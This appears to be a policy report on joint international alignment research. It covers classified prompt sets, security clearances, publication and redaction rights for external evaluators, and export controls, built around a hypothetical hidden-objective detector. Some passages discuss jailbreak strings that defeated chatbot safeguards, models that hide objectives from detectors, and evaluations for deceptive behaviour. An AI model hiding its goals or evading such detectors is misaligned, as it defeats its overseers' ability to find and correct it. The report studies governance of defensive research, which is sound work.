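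An alignment project could copy this by having a joint team build the detector while B's staff alone run it on B's prompts. At EPURE, both countries may know how the X-ray machine works, so neither has to put its secrets into something the other keeps secret. In the example, however, B's secret prompts have to go into the company's secret model. Either the prompts must go to the company's computers, the weights to B's, or both to a secure site that both sides trust. The third option is closest to EPURE and probably the best, but someone has to build and run the site.

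### How far the nuclear analogy holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology develops quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are not closely alike. It can supply concepts, make ambitious proposals thinkable, and show which policies would fail for AI because the two fields differ.

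That defence is reasonable, but it is a better argument for learning from nuclear history than for copying it. For joint research, the most important difference is who owns the secrets. Under the 1958 agreement and Teutates, governments control the weapons programmes and can bind the laboratories that work for them. In an alignment project, the company holds the model, so governments cannot simply promise one another access to it.

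France and Britain took almost four years from the start of work on EPURE's foundations to the first experiment. That was acceptable because warheads stay in service for decades, but an alignment team could not wait that long for a secure site.

Alignment research also differs from weapons research in who needs the results. Civilians have no use for a warhead design, but any company that sells a capable model could use a method for detecting hidden objectives, which would make its customers safer.

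### A proposal for the UK and US institutes

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes rules for what UK AISI and its American counterpart, now US CAISI, should give the international network of institutes. When something seems useful to share, an institute should ask whether the information is proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase security risks. If both answers are no, the institute should share it by default. If either is yes, the institute should withhold it from the network for now, but might still share it with a trusted ally. Institutes should decide unclear cases individually.

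| Thurnherr's category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons from running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Early safety research, detailed evaluation methods, risk forecasts, test results after a model's release |
| Do not share with the network for now | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, weights, reports of cyberattacks on AI companies |

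The tests are simple enough for officials to use, and they account for the institutes' dependence on companies. If UK AISI passed a company's confidential results to nine other governments, the company might stop cooperating. Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are broad and that the framework would need revising if institutes gained the power to compel disclosure.

The main weakness is that a "yes" to either question blocks sharing, however large the benefit. Suppose UK AISI found before a model's release that it would help attackers break into hospital computer systems. The finding would be proprietary and dangerous to leak, so the rules would stop UK AISI from sharing it with the network just when other governments most needed a warning. A short warning without technical details would reduce the problem, and Thurnherr allows for less detailed versions of some sensitive reports.

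In the example, the detector's training code would probably fall in the middle category once the researchers had removed details of the company's model. The list of weaknesses would fall in the most restricted category. But A, B and C are trusted allies with a joint project, so they could use the exception to share the list among themselves.

### Should governments classify alignment findings?

A government that classified alignment findings as a rule would be assuming that the findings reveal weaknesses attackers can exploit, that rivals would gain from them, and that they could be kept secret. It would also be assuming that secrecy would protect safety more than it would reduce it by keeping the findings from other developers.

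The assumption holds for some products of alignment research but not for much of the rest. Some findings reveal weaknesses, such as a list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Thurnherr adds that methods for drawing out a model's dangerous capabilities can help people misuse it, and that leaked results can point rivals towards research they had not considered promising. The United States already treats related work as secret. In a June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the president told agencies to create a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities and to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". But a statistical method for estimating rare failures, or a training method that makes a model's goals easier to predict, does not reveal weaknesses in any particular system.

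Sharing alignment research with a rival can help or harm the allies, depending on how the rival uses it. Research that makes a model safer can also make it more reliable, and so more useful to a competing company or a hostile army. But if a rival's model acts against its developer's intentions, the damage may spread to other countries. The United States has shared some nuclear safety knowledge with Russia for similar reasons. Jeffrey Ding, in a study of such cases that Hatz reviews, found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. This is a reason to share general safety methods widely but keep details of particular systems among allies.

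Secrecy has a poor record over long periods. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build the atomic bomb. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas about powerful AI would leak and rivals would stay close behind. Katja Grace found that the physicist Leó Szilárd's earlier campaign for secrecy about fission had limited or ambiguous success. Alignment researchers work in many universities and companies, so others may also make the same discovery independently. But secrecy may still hold for the few weeks a company needs to repair its model.

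The strongest objection to classification is the harm to other developers. Most of their engineers have no clearance, and many work in countries to which the information could not be released. If A classified the method for building the detector, those engineers would have to reinvent it or do without. A list of weaknesses in one company's model is less useful to them, but the same jailbreak often works on several models, so the other affected developers should get a confidential warning.

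Governments should therefore not classify alignment findings as a whole category. They have a good case for restricting working attacks, unrepaired weaknesses and tests based on intelligence. For unrepaired weaknesses, it will often be enough for the company that owns the model to keep them confidential, which also lets its own engineers see them. If the United States classifies a weakness, its executive order on classification allows it to name an event that ends the secrecy, and the repair of the model is a better choice than the ten-year default.

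### A paper that depends on B's test set

Suppose the detector flags 12 of B's 400 prompts as showing signs of a hidden objective in the company's real model, and the researchers want to publish the result. If they quote or paraphrase a prompt, the paper must carry the same classification as the prompt set. The total of 12 in 400 probably reveals nothing about the prompts, but a breakdown by topic might. If 10 of the 12 came from a group of 40 prompts about purchasing, readers would learn that B worries about attacks on its purchasing systems and that the model looks weak there.

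B has to decide which of these numbers the researchers may publish. It should do so before the project starts, in a classification guide, a document that lists what is secret about a subject and at what level. The guide could state, for example, that the size of the set and the overall score are unclassified but the topics and scores by topic are secret. If B waits for the results, it may be tempted to release only the flattering ones, and the researchers cannot know in advance whether they will be able to publish a paper.

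The researchers should also keep B's classified prompts out of the detector's training. Otherwise, B could reasonably argue that the detector was classified too, because it derived partly from classified material. The company might then be unable to use a tool built for its own model. If the researchers train on public prompts and B's staff use the classified ones only for a final test, the detector stays unclassified and C's researchers never need to see B's prompts.

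The recordings of the model's activity during that test are harder to deal with, because neither B nor the company will want the other to keep them. The simplest solution is to calculate the scores at the secure site and delete the recordings, though nobody could later find out why the detector flagged a particular prompt. If B needs to investigate, it could keep the flagged recordings at the site and let one of the company's cleared engineers examine them there.

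The open paper can then report how well the detector separates altered copies of the model from clean ones on public prompts. Scientists with access to the model can check that result. The paper can also give the overall score from the secret test in one sentence, with the details in a classified annex for readers whom B approves. If only a small part of a document is secret, American officials must put that part in such an annex whenever practicable. If B refuses to release the score, the paper loses its only test on the prompts that matter most to B, but the researchers can still publish the method and the public results.

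## Security clearances and nationality

B may agree to release its prompts to C's government and still refuse to let a particular researcher from C read them. That researcher also needs a personnel clearance, which is a government's finding that a person may be trusted with classified information up to a given level. The researcher's employer may need a facility clearance, a similar finding about an organisation's management, buildings and computers. In the American system, a university needs a facility clearance even if its staff handle classified information only at another organisation's site.

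A clearance holder can see classified information only if whoever controls it accepts that they have a need to know, meaning that a specific task requires it. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees American vetting, counts people who are eligible for access to secrets but do not have it. Researchers usually cannot apply for a clearance themselves. In Britain, the department responsible for a post decides what level of clearance it needs, according to the UK government's *National security vetting* (2024).

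The two main British clearance levels are Security Check (SC), for regular access to SECRET material, and Developed Vetting (DV), for TOP SECRET. For SC, officials check criminal records, credit history and MI5's files. DV adds a full review of the person's finances, a long interview and conversations with referees. The Institute for Government's *Government security vetting* explains that assessors weigh everything they find, including how open the applicant has been, against the needs of the role rather than applying a fixed pass mark.

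### How one ally recognises another's clearance

Allies do not usually repeat each other's security vetting. If two countries have a general security agreement, the security authority in the researcher's country certifies to its counterpart that the researcher holds a clearance at a stated level until a stated date.

To arrange a visit to B's secure site, the researcher's employer sends a request through C's government, normally some weeks ahead, giving the dates, the subject and the classification level of the information involved. B can refuse the request. For longer work, C can second the researcher to B's institute for a year or two. Secondees work alongside B's staff but see only what B has released to C, so they may have to leave for part of a meeting.

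The United States gives full clearances only to its own citizens, though they may hold a second nationality. A foreigner with rare expertise can get limited access, but only to information that the US government could release to that person's own country, and only if investigators can check the previous ten years of their background. Britain is more flexible about nationality but normally expects several years of residence, because its investigators need records to check.

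Suppose C employs an Indian citizen and clears her under its own rules. B has released its prompts to C, not to India, so C would normally have to ask B before showing them to her. Dual nationals of B and C usually raise few difficulties. A dual national of C and a country that B distrusts may need B to approve them individually, even with a valid clearance from C.

Recognising another government's clearances also means relying on its vetting. In autumn 2026 a Canadian intern at NATO was under arrest on espionage allegations. *Security screening mostly 'unimpeachable' but 'there are gaps'* (Baxter, 2026) reports that Canada's public safety minister confirmed the intern had received a clearance and acknowledged gaps in the system. *National security screening system can be strengthened, senior adviser to Carney says* (Bronskill, 2026) reports that a senior adviser to the prime minister then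 suggested a government-wide registry of clearance information. Such a registry would also help allies, because a certificate's reliability depends on the records behind it.

In April 2026, the British prime minister ordered a review of the vetting system after a dispute over the vetting of Peter Mandelson, a former ambassador to Washington. The head of the civil service confirmed that the Foreign Office's power to override vetting decisions had been suspended (Romeo (2026), in *Letter from Dame Antonia Romeo DCB*). An ally that accepts British clearances has good reason to ask who can overrule the vetting officers.

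### Clearances under AUKUS

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which cooperate on submarines and other defence technology under AUKUS, have eased these rules further than most allies. In 2024 the United States changed its arms export regulations to let certain dual nationals who work for approved British and Australian organisations receive classified defence articles without separate American approval, provided they hold a security clearance.

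The three AUKUS governments do not appear to have created a common clearance. The UK's published text of their naval propulsion agreement lets each government share information only if it judges that the risk to itself is not unreasonable. The United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS assessing defence trade control reforms in Australia and the United States* lists a mechanism for "genuinely trilateral industrial security standards" among the work still to be done. If three close allies with a submarine programme have not merged their vetting, A, B and C should not expect to do so for one research tool.

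### How long vetting takes

| Level | Group | Time |
|---|---|---|
| British SC | All applicants | Target: 85% within 25 days |
| British DV | All applicants | Target: 85% within 95 days |
| US Secret | Whole executive branch | 85 days on average |
| US Secret | Contractors | 197 days |
| US Top Secret | Whole executive branch | 148 days on average |
| US Top Secret | Contractors | 243 days |

The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* gives the British targets. In April 2022 the vetting service completed only 7% of DV cases on time. A minister told Parliament in April 2026 that the service was meeting its targets, but refused to give detailed figures (Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026)). The targets also allow some cases to take much longer, and the Institute for Government warns that DV can take more than six months.

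The American averages for the whole executive branch cover January to March 2026 and only the fastest 90% of cases, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). They have fallen quickly since the previous quarter, when a Top Secret case took 205 days. Waits have grown for contractors, the group that most resembles university researchers. A contractor's Secret clearance took 156 days in late 2025, according to *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site that follows the official figures. A later ClearanceJobs report put it at 197 days, including 117 days for officials to decide after the investigation.

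These numbers are rough. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined the official statistics for spring 2024 and found many inaccurate or incomplete. Of the 42 timeliness statistics it sampled, 36 were wrong, according to *DCSA Processing Times*, an article on another recruitment site.

Australia, a possible model for C, is in between. Its vetting agency, AGSVA, reports that clearances at Negative Vetting 1, the level that gives access to SECRET material, took 70 days over the past year (AGSVA, 2026).

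### How many AI researchers come from abroad

The Economist traced the education of almost 4,000 researchers with papers at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, in December 2025. Of those at American institutions, about 35% had a first degree from China and about the same share had one from the United States. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes a 2019 sample in which the Chinese share was 27% and the American share 31%.

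The country where a researcher earned their first degree is a fair guide to where they grew up but a poor guide to their citizenship. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, and 87 were still at American institutions six years later. Some will have become citizens, though most younger researchers have not had time to. According to Myers (2026), in *Identification and Development of AI Talent in the United States*, international students earned more than half of AI-related master's degrees in the United States.

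The Economist acknowledges that figures from the conference may also overstate China's share, because Chinese academics have stronger reasons to publish there. Among 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including designers and managers, 15% had a degree from a Chinese institution.

### How much of the team could start

Suppose C's team has 20 researchers with the same mix of backgrounds as the American authors at NeurIPS. Seven are citizens who took their first degree in C, and the other 13 came from abroad. Assume that five of the 13 have become citizens of C and the other eight are citizens of countries outside the project. B's prompts are SECRET, and nobody on the team has a clearance yet.

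The five naturalised citizens will probably wait longer, because investigators have to check records abroad. The American figures don't separate out such people, but they do show how slow the slow cases are. In spring 2026, Secret-level investigations took 49 days on average for the fastest 90% and 57 days for all cases. The slowest tenth must therefore have averaged

(57 − 0.9 × 49) / 0.1 = 129 days

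or about 2.6 times as long as the rest. Assume that the five take 2.6 times the usual period. Add 30 days for everyone, as a guess, for C to certify the clearance and B to approve the person. Assume also that everyone passes and that B makes no exceptions for the eight foreign citizens.

| If C vets as fast as | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, exactly on target | 6 of 20 (30%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
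| The US executive branch | 0 | 7 of 20 (35%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| The US, for contractors | 0 | 0 | 7 of 20 (35%) |

The two American rows apply the average time to every researcher, so in practice a few would start earlier and a few later. The last row also depends on the factor of 2.6. If that factor applies only to the investigation, and not to the decision after it, the five naturalised citizens would start after about 320 days, and the number of researchers who have started by 12 months would rise to 12. Australian times give the same result as those of the executive branch.

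Faster vetting helps in the first six months, but citizenship limits how many team members can eventually read the prompts. That number would be 17 if ten of the 13 researchers from abroad had become citizens, and nine if only two had.

American agencies shorten the delay with preliminary determinations, which let new staff begin work after a few basic checks. About 80% of workers start this way, and the checks took 11 days for Secret-level posts in spring 2026. But B has no obligation to treat a partial check by C as a clearance. Hiring people who already hold a clearance is more promising, since the US Department of War takes up to two days to accept one from elsewhere in the department, but alignment researchers with clearances are hard to find.

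### Three ways to staff the project

A, B and C could try to clear everyone. The researchers who build the detector could then read the prompts it fails on, which is the quickest way to find out why it fails. But on these assumptions the project would lose eight of its 20 researchers, and the rest might wait most of a year. Clearing everyone makes sense only if the research itself depends on secrets, as warhead physics does.

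They could instead clear a group of three or four people to take questions from the rest of the team, run the tests and send back vetted answers. The group could safely say whether the detector does worse on prompts of more than 500 words. It couldn't safely say how many of the flagged prompts mention invoices, because any number above zero would reveal one of B's topics. The team could also learn this by accident if it asked for the score on all 400 prompts and then for the score on those that don't mention invoices. The group would therefore have to record every answer and check each new one against the record. An experiment that would normally take minutes could take days, and the other 16 team members would have to wait for the group's answers.

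The last option is to keep the work unclassified and bring in cleared reviewers at the end. Secrecy would then not stop any of the 20 researchers from starting at once. The danger is that the detector may work on public prompts but fail on B's. The team would learn this only when the money had nearly run out, and nobody who understands the detector could look at the failures.

This last option still looks best for the example project, but C should nominate three or four researchers for clearance on the first day. B's staff can run the secret test without them, but C's researchers know how the detector works and can see why it missed something. Even at the speed of American contractor vetting, those without complicated foreign ties would be cleared after about seven and a half months. B could then test an early version while there is still time to change it.

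### Does a two-class team harm the research?

Requiring everyone on the team to hold a clearance would exclude anyone who can't get one, and the other arrangements would all divide the team. The objection to dividing it is that researchers without clearances will do worse work because they can't see all the evidence, and that good ones will leave. The division would also largely follow nationality, which is harder to accept than a division by expertise.

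Some evidence suggests that suspicion does damage. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey of university researchers who identify as Chinese, in which 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Some Chinese researchers at American AI meetings feel they have to explain that they are not corporate spies, according to The Economist. Vetting may add to this. A British parliamentary committee found that most vetting officers were "still white, male, and middle-aged", and that their own backgrounds shaped how they worked.

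None of this evidence covers what happens inside a mixed team, though, and most of the Chinese researchers in the 2019 sample stayed in the United States despite the suspicion. The closest precedent is EPURE, the French and British warhead laboratory, which has mixed X-ray teams. Both countries have secrets to keep there, so neither side's scientists have lower status. In the example project, however, B's staff would know things that C's staff do not.

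The objection is therefore strong against the question-and-answer design, where a few cleared people control everyone else's experiments. It is weaker where the main research is open to the whole team and the secret test is a small part at the end. An Indian or Chinese citizen could lead the design of the detector without seeing B's prompts. Before C hires anyone, B should say which tasks need a clearance and which nationalities it will accept for them, so that nobody moves abroad for a job and then finds part of it closed to them.

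## Rights to publish

The researchers may be unable to publish the detector's training code even if the team has kept B's prompts out of it, so that nobody needs a clearance to read it. Whoever paid for the work, or lent a model for it, may have a contractual right to see the paper before publication, delay it, remove parts of it or block it. People tend to call all of these rights "review", although they differ greatly in strength.

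### Kinds of control over publication

| Term | Meaning | In the example project |
|---|---|---|
| Right to publish | The researchers decide whether and when to publish | C's university posts the paper without asking anyone |
| Duty to publish | The researchers must make their results public | They release the training code even if they would rather sell it |
| Review for comment | A funder reads the draft, and the authors may ignore its suggestions | A's officials question the statistics |
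| Right to delay | A funder or company can hold the paper for a fixed time | The company gets 60 days to repair its model |
| Right to redact | A funder or company can remove particular passages | The company takes out the size of the layer |
| Veto | A funder or company can stop the paper | B blocks a result that embarrasses its ministries |

A duty to publish is the rarest of these arrangements, though CERN's member states wrote one into its founding treaty. The weaker controls can turn into stronger ones. A delay with no end date is a veto, and a right to redact is close to one if the company can remove the evidence for the main conclusion. Even a review for comment can keep researchers from publishing if the reviewer decides whether they get the next grant.

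### The American policy on fundamental research

In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was acquiring military technology through open science. A National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson concluded in 1982 that universities accounted for very little of the loss. In September 1985, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which is still the basis of American policy.

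The directive covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. These results are to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency must classify the research, and it should decide whether to do so before it awards the grant. It may not restrict unclassified fundamental research that it funds unless a statute provides for the restriction.

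NSDD-189 is presidential policy and binds only federal agencies. A company or an allied government can still ask for a veto over publication, and a university can agree to one. An American university that does so may lose an important exemption from export control.

The Commerce Department's export regulations do not apply to technology and software that result from fundamental research, as long as the researchers intend to publish them. Researchers meet that test only if they are free to publish. A sponsor may review the draft to catch proprietary information that it gave the researchers, or to protect a patent application if this delays publication only temporarily. But researchers who give the sponsor a general right to approve publication lose the exemption, even if the sponsor never refuses anything, because the results might never become public.

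Suppose a university in A, under American rules, gives the company a veto over papers about the detector. If the training code counts as controlled technology, showing it to a visiting Indian researcher could then require a licence. Under US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country is a "deemed export". The results qualify for the exemption again once every restriction on publishing them has expired. The exemption never covers the company's weights, because they are an input to the research.

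### The Alignment Project's answer

At a webinar in August 2025, applicants to the Alignment Project asked whether they would need approval to publish. The AI Security Institute said it would decide any restrictions case by case, depending on the funding source and project type. Standard reporting rules would generally apply to grants, while projects with venture capital might face further conditions on commercial or sensitive information. The institute told applicants to check with the funder before releasing results, and said it would agree on ways of sharing data across borders while applicants developed their full proposals.

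This flexibility makes sense because a paper on the theory of incentives needs no security review, while a project that investigates new threats, which the fund also accepts, could produce a working attack. But applicants can't tell in advance which rules they will get, and the funding agreement is "typically not negotiable". The answer also includes no time limit, no default if the funder fails to reply, and no appeal. Some of the coalition's members sell frontier models, so a researcher who might find a fault in one of those models would want to know these terms before signing. The fund could publish a few standard sets of terms, such as one for theory and one for attacks on real models, and assign each project to a set when shortlisting it.

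### What evaluators obtained from Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators face the same problem as the example project, because they study a company's model and want to publish what they find. Until recently they had weak rights to publish. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require testers to submit any publication for written approval. This gives OpenAI a veto, although OpenAI did approve critical work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published a report on GPT-5 under such a review. Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had removed, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said none of the redactions affected its conclusions.

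In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish the results. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto them, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic explains that some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

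METR's report of November 5 shows how much a company can remove from a report without having a veto over its publication. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published its main finding, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind it.

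A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the full METR report on November 27. Anthropic refused on December 4 because the redacted material could speed up other developers. The company's letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that a good reason not to publish material does not justify withholding it from a committee that scrutinises the industry.

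Byrne's distinction is useful for joint research because a government that funds a project may, like the committee, have only the published version to judge the work by. METR itself had fuller access earlier in the year. Its reviewers wrote the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) using a copy of an Anthropic risk report that included five passages missing from the public version, and they tried to mark the conclusions that depended on non-public evidence. The funders of an alignment project could ask for the same.

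OpenAI announced its own terms for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles in September already included time to fix problems before publication.

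Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about such models, so OpenAI keeps a veto over them. Transluce can appeal redactions, but only to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI foundation's board, which also receives the unredacted findings.

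OpenAI may ask Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, to redact confidential evidence, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such conditions and limits "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the pilot.

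NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken of "employee level" access. Their complaint is mainly about what evaluators can see. The 2026 terms on publication are a clear improvement on requiring written approval for every paper. Allied governments bring public money and can bargain together, so they should treat these terms as a minimum.

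### The International Technology Alliances

Britain and the United States have already used defence money to jointly fund research that was open from the start. In 2006 the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence set up the first International Technology Alliance, on network and information sciences. Its scientists studied how troops from different countries could share wireless networks, sensor data and decisions. The agreement was worth up to about $136 million over ten years, with the first five years committed.

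IBM led a consortium of about two dozen companies and universities from the two countries. The companies included Boeing and BBN, and the universities included Carnegie Mellon, Imperial College London and Southampton. When the first alliance ended in 2016, the two governments started another, on distributed analytics, which IBM also led. It ran until 2021, with partners such as Cardiff and Yale.

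The governments divided the first programme into basic research, which produced results for the public domain, and technology transition, which adapted those results for military or commercial use. They could restrict the transition work without restricting the basic research. The published papers carry a notice that both governments may reproduce them for their own purposes, regardless of the journal's copyright.

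The alliances produced hundreds of papers, some of which government scientists wrote with the universities and companies. Shiqiang Wang and colleagues, from IBM, Imperial, Penn State and the Army laboratory, published one of the best known in 2019. They studied devices that train a shared model without sending their data to a central computer, and worked out how often the devices should combine their results when computing power and bandwidth are short. Such shortages affect phones as much as army radios. Other researchers have cited the paper more than a thousand times. The first alliance also produced software, including the Gaian Database, which lets partners search one another's data where it is stored.

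The sponsors extended the first alliance to its full ten years and then paid for a second, which is the best evidence that they were satisfied. The papers show that the open part was productive. They do not show whether the same money spent separately would have bought less, or what either army gained, since transition work leaves less of a public record.

The scientists also had an easier task than alignment researchers do, because they could test most of their ideas in simulations or on their own equipment, without another company's most valuable product or a secret test set. A, B and C could still copy the division. C's researchers would develop the detector on models with freely available weights and publish everything, and a second agreement would cover trials on the company's model and B's prompts. Those trials should start early, because a detector built on a weaker model may fail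 on a frontier model.

### Should alignment results be public by default?

A published method is available to every developer, including those that no government in the project could easily reach. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Most large developers later used versions of it to make their chatbots follow instructions.

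The same case is the best argument for caution, because the method made the models more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size. Publishing the method may have sped up the race between developers as well as making their products easier to control. But much of the gain came from the models doing what people asked, which is the aim of alignment research. A funder that withheld every result with commercial value would withhold most of the methods that work. It seems better to withhold a result only if it adds a great deal to what models can do and little to people's control over them.

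Publication also lets other researchers find mistakes. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues described a way to find what a language model "knows" from its internal activity, without using answers labelled true or false. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the method by adding a random word, "banana" or "shed", to the end of each prompt. The method often detected which word had been added instead of which answer was true. A ministry that relied on a secret method with this fault would have false confidence in its models.

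Scientists in secret programmes can still criticise each other's work, as British and American warhead scientists do. This works when most of the experts are inside the programme. Most experts in alignment research are outside, and the person who would notice a mistake may be a student in a country that does not fund the programme.

Recruitment is a more practical reason to let researchers publish. A researcher on a two-year contract needs papers to get the next job, and a doctoral student needs a thesis that examiners can read. AI companies hire good people for work they can't publish, but those companies pay far more than a university in C could. The freedom to publish is one of the few things a public project can offer that a company may not.

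As with classification, the case for withholding research is strongest when it reveals weaknesses that haven't been fixed. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used openly available models to generate strings of text that defeated safeguards, and found that many of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots. They told the companies before publishing. A company can block the strings in a paper, but anyone with the method can generate more. But developers also need to know the method to test their own models against it. This argues more for delaying publication and leaving out the working attacks than for permanent secrecy.

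Publishing exactly how a detector works carries a different risk, because a developer can then train its model until the detector's score falls, and may end up with a model that hides its objective better. The project can reduce this risk by publishing the method but withholding some fitted detectors and test prompts.

When a funder wants to withhold research, nobody is likely to argue for publishing it, because the benefits are spread across people who will never know what they missed. The rule should therefore require a funder that objects to publication to give a reason by a set deadline.

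### A publication clause for the example project

1. The researchers may publish any result 30 days after sending the draft to A, B, C and the company.
2. Within those 30 days, any of the four may object to a passage in writing. The objection must show that the passage contains classified information, contains confidential information the company supplied, or would help someone exploit a weakness the company has not repaired. An unfavourable finding is not a ground for objection.
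3. If nobody objects in time, the researchers may publish. Silence does not release classified information.
4. The researchers remove classified or confidential passages. They hold back the details of an unrepaired weakness until the company repairs it or 90 days have passed since the company received them, whichever comes first.
5. Either side may appeal within 7 days to three scientists, one chosen by each government, none of whom works for the company. They decide by majority within 21 days, and if they fail to, the researchers may publish anything that is not classified or still within the 90 days. They may extend the 90 days once, by up to 60. They cannot declassify anything, but they can require a senior official of the government concerned to review the objection and answer in writing.
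6. The researchers may always state that they removed something, at whose request, and how this limits their conclusions. The three governments receive the full text in confidence, apart from classified details that the originating government has not released to them.

An unopposed paper can be published after 30 days, a delay within the range that American universities commonly accept from sponsors. A dispute over confidential information takes at most 58 days. The 90-day period for weaknesses follows a common practice in software security. In 2024 OpenAI aimed to authorise, within 90 days, the disclosure of flaws that outsiders found in its products. For flaws that OpenAI finds in other companies' software, its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* does not commit the company to strict timelines, but allows publication with the vendor's permission or, in some circumstances, without it.

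Suppose the team uses public prompts to find 15 weaknesses in the company's model. It sends the list and a draft paper to the company and the three governments on the same day. B can warn its ministries at once. If B's intelligence service would rather exploit a weakness than see it repaired, it can't hide the weakness from the company, which already has the list.

The company objects to all 15. By day 90 it has repaired 11, and the researchers publish those. The company asks for more time on the other four. The panel refuses the extension for one, because the prompts are already circulating online and leaving them out of the paper would protect nobody. It grants 60 days for the other three, and the company repairs two of them.

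The last weakness comes from the way the company trained the model, and removing it would take months of retraining. Under the draft clause, the researchers could publish a working attack on day 150 against a model that millions of people may be using. With no deadline, the company could leave the weakness unrepaired indefinitely. The clause should therefore let the researchers publish, after 150 days, the kind of weakness, how often the attack works and the fact that the company has not repaired it. They would withhold the working prompts until the panel releases them, and the panel would reconsider every 90 days. This would give the company a strong reason to hurry, though a skilled attacker might still build an attack from the description alone.

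An American university would need to check this clause against the exemption for fundamental research before signing. The exemption allows a patent review and a check for a sponsor's proprietary information. The clause's hold on unrepaired weaknesses is neither, so the results it covers would probably lose the exemption until the hold ended. The provision on confidential information could also put the exemption at risk, because a company that only lends its model may not count as a sponsor. A, B and C can limit the problem by putting the trials on the company's model under the second agreement, which would include this clause, and leaving the development of the detector free of any right to object.

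## Export controls on models, software and knowledge

Even if the company agrees to lend its model and B agrees to release its prompts, A's export law could still prevent C's researchers from accessing the model. Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge to another country. A security clearance does not exempt anyone from these controls, so a researcher from C is still a foreigner under A's export law, even if B trusts them with its secret prompts.

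### Exports, re-exports and deemed exports

The United States has two main sets of export rules. The State Department controls weapons and other military items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls most other goods, software and technology through the Export Administration Regulations. A commercial frontier model falls under the Commerce rules, if either set applies.

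| Term | Meaning in the Commerce rules | In the example project, if A has American law |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled technology | Information needed to develop, produce or use an item, if the rules restrict where it may go | Possibly the model's weights |
| Export | Sending an item out of the country | The company sends the weights to B |
| Re-export | Sending an American item from one foreign country to another | B passes the weights to C |
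| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States | The company gives an Indian researcher in A a copy of the weights |
| Deemed re-export | Releasing it abroad to a national of a third country | B gives an Indian researcher a copy |

A deemed export needs a licence if sending the same technology to the recipient's home country would need one. The home country is that of the recipient's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). An Indian researcher who has become a citizen of C is therefore treated as being from C. The State Department is stricter and considers every citizenship a person has held.

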